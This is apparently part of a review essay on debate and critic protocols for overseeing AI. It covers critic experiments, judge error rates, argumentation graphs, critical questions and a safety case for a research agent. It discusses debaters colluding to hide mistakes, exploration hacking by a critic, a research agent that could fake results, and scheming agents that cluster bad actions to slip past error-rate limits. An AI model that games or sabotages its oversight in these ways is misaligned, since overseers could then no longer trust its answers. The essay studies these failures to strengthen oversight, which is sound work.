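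On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this. But using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed accuracy on any task. Rebuttals helped with the programming problems and puzzles but hurt with the proofs. Choosing the best rebuttal also added little.

Most of the benefit in this experiment came with assigning the critic an opposing role, and rewarding it for winning added little. That may be because Arcadia Alignment had already prompted the critic to argue that the solution was wrong and never concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic had to learn to stop conceding. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a judge needs objections but not a critic rewarded for winning.

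A follow-up comment on the post gives further evidence for the same point. Averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques considerably improved the choice of solutions. Picking out the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, where finding a counterexample was just within the model's ability. One program was supposed to calculate how many moves a token, moving at random from the centre of a star-shaped network, takes on average to visit every point. A weak critique and a strong one both tested a star with two arms, each one step long, for which the program gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the token takes one move to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. The weak critique wrongly gave the answer as 6, which matched the program's output,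 so the judge still gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. The strong critique wrongly gave it as 4 and called the program broken, and the judge's probability fell to zero. The judge, who had to answer in one word, was right to reject the program but was convinced by an incorrect calculation.

Arcadia Alignment's result conflicts with one of Kenton and colleagues' findings. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside the generator did no better than no critic, and neither did a version that allowed draws. They concluded that the critic and generator must train together, but published no figures for these runs.

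The results probably conflict because training lets a generator reuse a trick across problems, while selection only compares solutions to the same problem. Such tricks seem to spread easily. In the DeepMind experiment, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did, presumably because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics varies. A generator could therefore learn to beat an unchanging critic on every problem, and a critic that keeps learning might stop it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks, and that choosing among so few samples may be too weak to show what a trained critic adds.

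### Debaters that didn't learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent (the estimator) gives probabilities for the subclaims of the proponent (the prover) instead of attacking one. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and a more capable model decided whether the last subclaim was true. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models also showed no clear improvement.

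Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence for that is weak, because the smallest prover trained for at most 100 rounds, was updated only every fifth round, and hardly changed from the model it started as. Their abstract describes strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information, but a prover that changed so little can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator.

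In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it had access to the passage. If the prover can't split a claim sensibly, the experiment doesn't test how the incentives would affect a prover that can. The reward also wasn't constant-sum, because the estimator learned from the more capable model's verdicts and not from the prover's losses.

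The authors don't think their result refutes the protocol. They recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reasonably accurate, and only then letting a prover compete against it. The prover would then at least have an opponent whose mistakes are worth finding, but if Kenton and colleagues are right about unchanging critics, the estimator would have to keep learning once the prover began.

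## What the choice of roles means for an oversight protocol

The designer of a debate protocol must decide what the opponent may do, what it is rewarded for and what the judge must settle. Theories of dialogue have rules for most of these choices. But theorists mostly designed those rules for people who could assess each other's answers, so a rule that works between equals may fail when the judge is weak.

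### Denying an answer or only doubting it

An opponent who only asks for reasons leaves the whole burden of proof with the proponent. This suits a critic that sees a gap in an argument but has nothing better to offer. However, answering a doubt often takes much more work than raising it.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which each turn reveals one true fact and the judge can take in only a fixed number. Suppose a report is sound only if all 20 of its entries are correct, and the judge considers each unseen entry equally likely to be right or wrong. With ten turns, an honest proponent can show only ten correct entries. The judge then gives the report about a one in a thousand chance of being sound, so the opponent wins by spending its turns on irrelevant facts.

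The result changes if the opponent has to name an entry that is wrong. The judge looks at that entry, finds it correct and rules for the proponent. But an opponent who rightly suspects a mistake and can't find it now loses too, which is how obfuscated arguments succeed. Aristotle's limit on doubt suggests a compromise. The opponent may start by asking for reasons, but once the proponent has given enough of them, the opponent must say which one is wrong or why they don't support the conclusion. This stops an opponent from winning by asking "Why?" forever, but it doesn't solve obfuscation.

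### Conceding a point

In a critical discussion, a party whose case has failed must concede. Concessions save the judge from hearing arguments that nobody believes any more, and they are informative when the party had a reason not to concede. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, criticize debate research for treating concessions as noise even when a debater gave up a provably false position.

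Debaters may concede for bad reasons. Models that could change their answers often gave up correct ones, which left the judge no disagreement to weigh. Debaters may also collude. Kovařík and Carey point out that if both debaters gain when both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes. A protocol can reduce the first risk by letting a debater withdraw an objection but keeping it in the transcript, where the judge can still check it.

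### Holding debaters to what they have said

Hamblin lets players take back what they have said, which Lorenzen doesn't allow. Kovařík and Carey think binding commitments are critical to AI debate, because they let a judge test a large claim at a single point. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear. The other replies that a certain pixel in the patch is white, which it couldn't be if the patch were the ear. The judge can then find out which debater is wrong by inspecting that pixel.

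A binding rule also penalizes honest mistakes, and it does little good if debaters can change what their words mean. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but together they don't support the conclusion. Walton and Krabbe's combination of a permissive and a rigorous game seems a reasonable model. Debaters could openly revise their general case but would have to stand by their definitions and the specific claim they send to the judge.

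### Having the last word

Lorenzen's game ends only when a player runs out of moves, and that player loses. AI debates usually end after a fixed number of turns, so the last speaker can make a bold claim that nobody gets to answer. In an extreme case, the question might be whether a report contains an odd number of errors. Each newly revealed error reverses the answer, so a judge who never expects another error sides with whoever spoke last.

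Choosing the speaking order at random is fair to the debaters but doesn't help the judge. Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate in both orders and comparing the results. Suppose the judge ends up 30 percent confident in a claim when one debater speaks last and 70 percent when the other does. In their model, debaters then do equally well with any answer in that range, so the accepted answer could be 20 points off even if the truth is in the middle. A large difference is therefore a bad sign, but a small one proves little, because in the example with 20 entries the opponent wins whoever speaks last.

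In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o was sensitive to speaking order as a judge, and the smaller Qwen model was less so. Kenton and colleagues consider their critic's advantage from speaking second partly useful, because it forces the generator to write a more convincing solution.

### Deciding the dispute or checking one point

The parties to a critical discussion agree in advance how they will test their claims. A protocol can also set the test in advance, by having the judge check one disputed step instead of weighing the whole exchange. This saves the judge time and gives the debaters less opportunity to sway the judge with rhetoric, but only if the step settles the dispute and the judge can assess it out of context.

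Checking a single point may be harder for people than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Checking a single point probably works best for claims that can be checked by calculation, like the one about the median program.

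### How often a critic should object

Whether a critic helps also depends on how it affects the judge's verdicts on right answers. In an invented example, an AI model answers correctly 70 percent of the time. When nobody objects, the judge rejects 5 percent of right answers and accepts 60 percent of wrong ones. After an objection, the judge rejects 20 percent of right answers and accepts 30 percent of wrong ones. A selective critic objects to 80 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, and the judge infers nothing from its silence.

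Without a critic, the judge's error rate is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 21.5 percent. The table compares this with the error rates with each of the two critics. It also shows the rates for a second judge who rejects only 6 percent of right answers after an objection but is otherwise the same.

| Critic | First judge's errors | Second judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Objects to everything | 23.0% | 13.2% |
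| Objects selectively | 14.8% | 14.3% |

A critic that objects to every answer halves the share of wrong answers that get past the first judge, but it makes that judge slightly worse overall because there are more right answers than wrong ones and the judge rejects 15 percent more of the right ones. Bad objections hardly affect the second judge, so objecting to every answer works better there because it catches wrong answers that a selective critic misses. With these numbers, constant objection beats selective objection if the judge rejects fewer than about 7.7 percent of right answers after an objection, and it beats having no critic if the judge rejects fewer than about 17.9 percent.

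The critic should object more selectively as the model improves. If 90 percent of the model's answers were right, a critic that always objected would double the first judge's error rate, from 10.5 to 21 percent.

The comparison changes if the verdicts are used to train the model, because the training signal depends mainly on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. Without a critic, the first judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. A critic that always objects lowers both figures, to 80 and 30 percent, but widens the gap to 50 points. It could therefore improve the training signal even while making the verdicts worse. A critic that objects selectively still does best with this judge, with a gap of 58 points.

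The assumption about silence also matters. A judge who knew how selective the critic was could reject whatever the critic objected to, accept the rest, and be wrong only 9.5 percent of the time. But that judge would no longer be overseeing anything, and a dishonest critic could decide every case.

### Paying the critic for winning or for being right

A constant-sum reward won't stop a critic from objecting to right answers. In the example, an objection raises the chance of rejection from 5 to 20 percent for a right answer and from 40 to 70 percent for a wrong one. A critic that earns a point for every rejection should therefore always object, and DeepMind's critic nearly always did.

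A better rule follows the principle that whoever makes a claim must defend it. The critic gains a point if it objects and the judge rejects the answer, loses a point if it objects and the judge accepts the answer, and gets nothing if it agrees. Nobody needs to know the right answer to apply this rule. With the first judge, objecting to a right answer loses 0.6 points on average and objecting to a wrong one gains 0.4, so the critic does best by objecting only when it is more than 60 percent sure that the answer is wrong.

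The rule still rewards persuasion, so it works only while the judge resists most bad objections. If the critic learned in training to get more than half of right answers rejected, it would again gain by objecting to everything.

The rule also gives the critic less reason to object as the model improves. The selective critic earns about 0.075 points per answer when 70 percent of answers are right, but loses about 0.013 when 95 percent are right, because most of its few objections are then false alarms. At that point it would score better by agreeing with everything, but it would miss all the remaining mistakes, which may be the ones that matter most.

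Developers could avoid both problems by mixing in answers that people have already checked, including some deliberately wrong ones, and rewarding the critic for being right about those. A critic that couldn't tell them apart from the rest would have to be accurate on every answer. But the errors people can check may differ from the ones they need help finding, and a capable critic might learn to recognise the difference.

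### Turning a debate into a graph

Some researchers have tried to reduce how much the judge has to decide by representing a dispute as a graph, in which arrows show which arguments attack which. The approach goes back to a framework Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. A cautious way to settle such a dispute is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, discard whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat with what is left.

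Suppose the proponent says that the median program is correct, and the opponent offers the list 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample. The proponent replies that the specification allows the upper of the two middle values. If the opponent has no answer to the reply, the counterexample is defeated and the claim is accepted. If the opponent then quotes a specification that requires the average, the reply is defeated and the claim is rejected. The result depends only on which arguments attack which, so it would be the same if the last quotation were fake. Kovařík and Carey considered this kind of framework less relevant to AI debate for a similar reason, since it takes the arguments as given and they wanted to study how arguments relate to the facts.

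Later versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. One common method starts with a claim's initial strength b. Let A be the product of (1 − strength) over all its attackers, and S the same product over its supporters, with either equal to 1 if there are none. Then

final strength = b × (1 − (S − A)) if A ≤ S, and b + (1 − b) × (A − S) otherwise.

A claim that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.1 if one argument of strength 0.8 attacks it, and recovers to 0.4 if an argument of strength 0.6 supports it. Three weak objections of strength 0.3 each would bring it down to about 0.17 if no argument supported it. A critic could therefore win by making many weak objections, unless whoever assigns the strengths recognises that these objections are worth almost nothing, which takes the same skill as judging the debate.

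*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested such methods on six collections of real debates. In an earlier method, a model invents arguments for and against a claim and the formula combines them. That method was right about 65 percent of the time, while the same model was right 74 percent of the time when asked directly. The paper's own method builds its arguments from what the speakers said and starts from a second model's estimate of the answer. It reached 78.4 percent, but the second model alone reached 77.0 percent, so the graph added only 1.4 percentage points.

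The models in these tests mostly had to predict who won or whether someone changed their mind, so a method that modelled persuasion perfectly would score perfectly even if the winners were wrong. Han and colleagues' fact-checking tests are more relevant to oversight. Their method treats the more credible of two contradictory sources as attacking the less credible one, and accepts whatever survives. One version did better than answering directly from the same sources in all six comparisons. But a false source with a high credibility score defeats every true source that contradicts it.

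A graph could still help a judge keep track of a long exchange. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four older models the text of debates without the graph's arrows and asked them to rank the arguments. They compared these rankings with ones calculated from the graph, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On short debates, the correlation averaged 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 with worked examples. On the two longest debates, scenes from the play *Twelve Angry Men* with more than 30 arguments each, it was about 0.3 even with the examples. But the calculated rankings gave every argument the same initial strength, so a model that ranked an argument lower because it was bad in itself would have scored worse.

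Researchers who build these graphs with AI have also tried using an opponent only in some cases. *From Argument Components to Graphs*, a 2026 paper, has a proponent and an opponent debate how two statements are related, but skips the debate when confidence in the first prediction is high enough. This saves computing power but leaves high-confidence mistakes unchallenged. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that an AI reviewer caught nearly all structural defects in such graphs but also objected to almost one in ten correct graphs. They recommend running exact checks first and holding a debate only when those checks and an AI review don't settle whether the graph is correct.

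### Questions that fit the argument

Another way to restrain an opponent is to fix its questions in advance. Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common forms of argument and listed *critical questions* for each. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) explains that these questions bring out the assumptions an argument relies on. If someone appeals to an expert, for example, one question is what exactly the expert said. The proponent's choice of argument determines the questions, so the opponent doesn't need to want to win and has less room to quibble.

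Henselmans and colleagues used this method to test nine models on 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. One model identified the form of each argument and adapted the questions to the case. The model under test answered them, and two judges scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. About 18 percent of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion, and the failure rate ranged from 1 percent for GPT-5.4 to 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These two models were also the judges, but they largely agreed about Claude's failures.

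The models contradicted themselves or abandoned an argument in only 2 percent of cases. They lost marks mostly for hedging a claim after it was questioned. Henselmans and colleagues admit that their scoring can't distinguish justified hedging from unjustified hedging, so it may penalise the kind of concession they think debate research undervalues.

The method can apply where nobody knows the right answer, but it measures how well a model defends its answer, not whether the answer is true. Two models could defend opposite verdicts equally well. Fixed questions also can't introduce a fact that only an opponent would know, such as the buyer's invoice from the body shop.

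A model trained on these scores might also choose whichever form of argument attracted the easiest questions. In at least a fifth of cases, the models already gave a justification that differed in form from their private reasoning, and they appealed to consequences about twice as often in their justifications. However, no common form was much easier to defend, so this may not matter yet. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, uses critical questions only as a first screen that takes little computation, which seems about right.

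### A safety case built on debate

Even a well-chosen set of roles can't show that a system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues set out what else a developer would have to establish in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

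1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim depends on ruling out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never raise a good objection, in order to keep it hidden from people. A reward for winning can't fix this, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. One proposed test is to keep training the critic against an unchanging proponent and see whether the proponent's reward falls. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees.

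For the second claim, they compare a real debate with an imaginary one that follows every argument and counterargument to the end. They need to show that the imaginary debate would give true answers and that the real one reaches the same conclusions. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, questions whose answers don't depend on tiny changes in the inputs, and human judgements without too much systematic error. When a question's answer does depend on tiny changes, they expect their protocol to return no answer, so they regard this requirement as a limit on usefulness more than on safety.

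The judges in the sketch are models that imitate people. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect AI systems to judge and people to design the rules and audit the results. Human judgement would then enter mainly through the choices described above.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that debate doesn't deal with changes between training and use. The sketch's third claim relies on continuing to debate the agent's actions and retraining the agent as it works. Correcting a mistake this way takes time, so the approach is suitable only if a few bad actions can't do much damage, which is the fourth claim.

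In the online version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports the fourth claim by estimating how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten, the agent performs 1,000 actions per run, and one action in 1,000 is bad. If errors were independent, about one run in ten million would contain ten or more. But a scheming agent's errors wouldn't be independent. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take ten bad actions in the hundredth, an average of one in 10,000. So besides a limit on the average error rate, the developer would need evidence that errors don't cluster.

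UK AISI says the argument isn't very strong with current techniques and presents it mainly as a research agenda. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce risks throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch than to most, because the sketch specifies how to train and contain the agent from the start.
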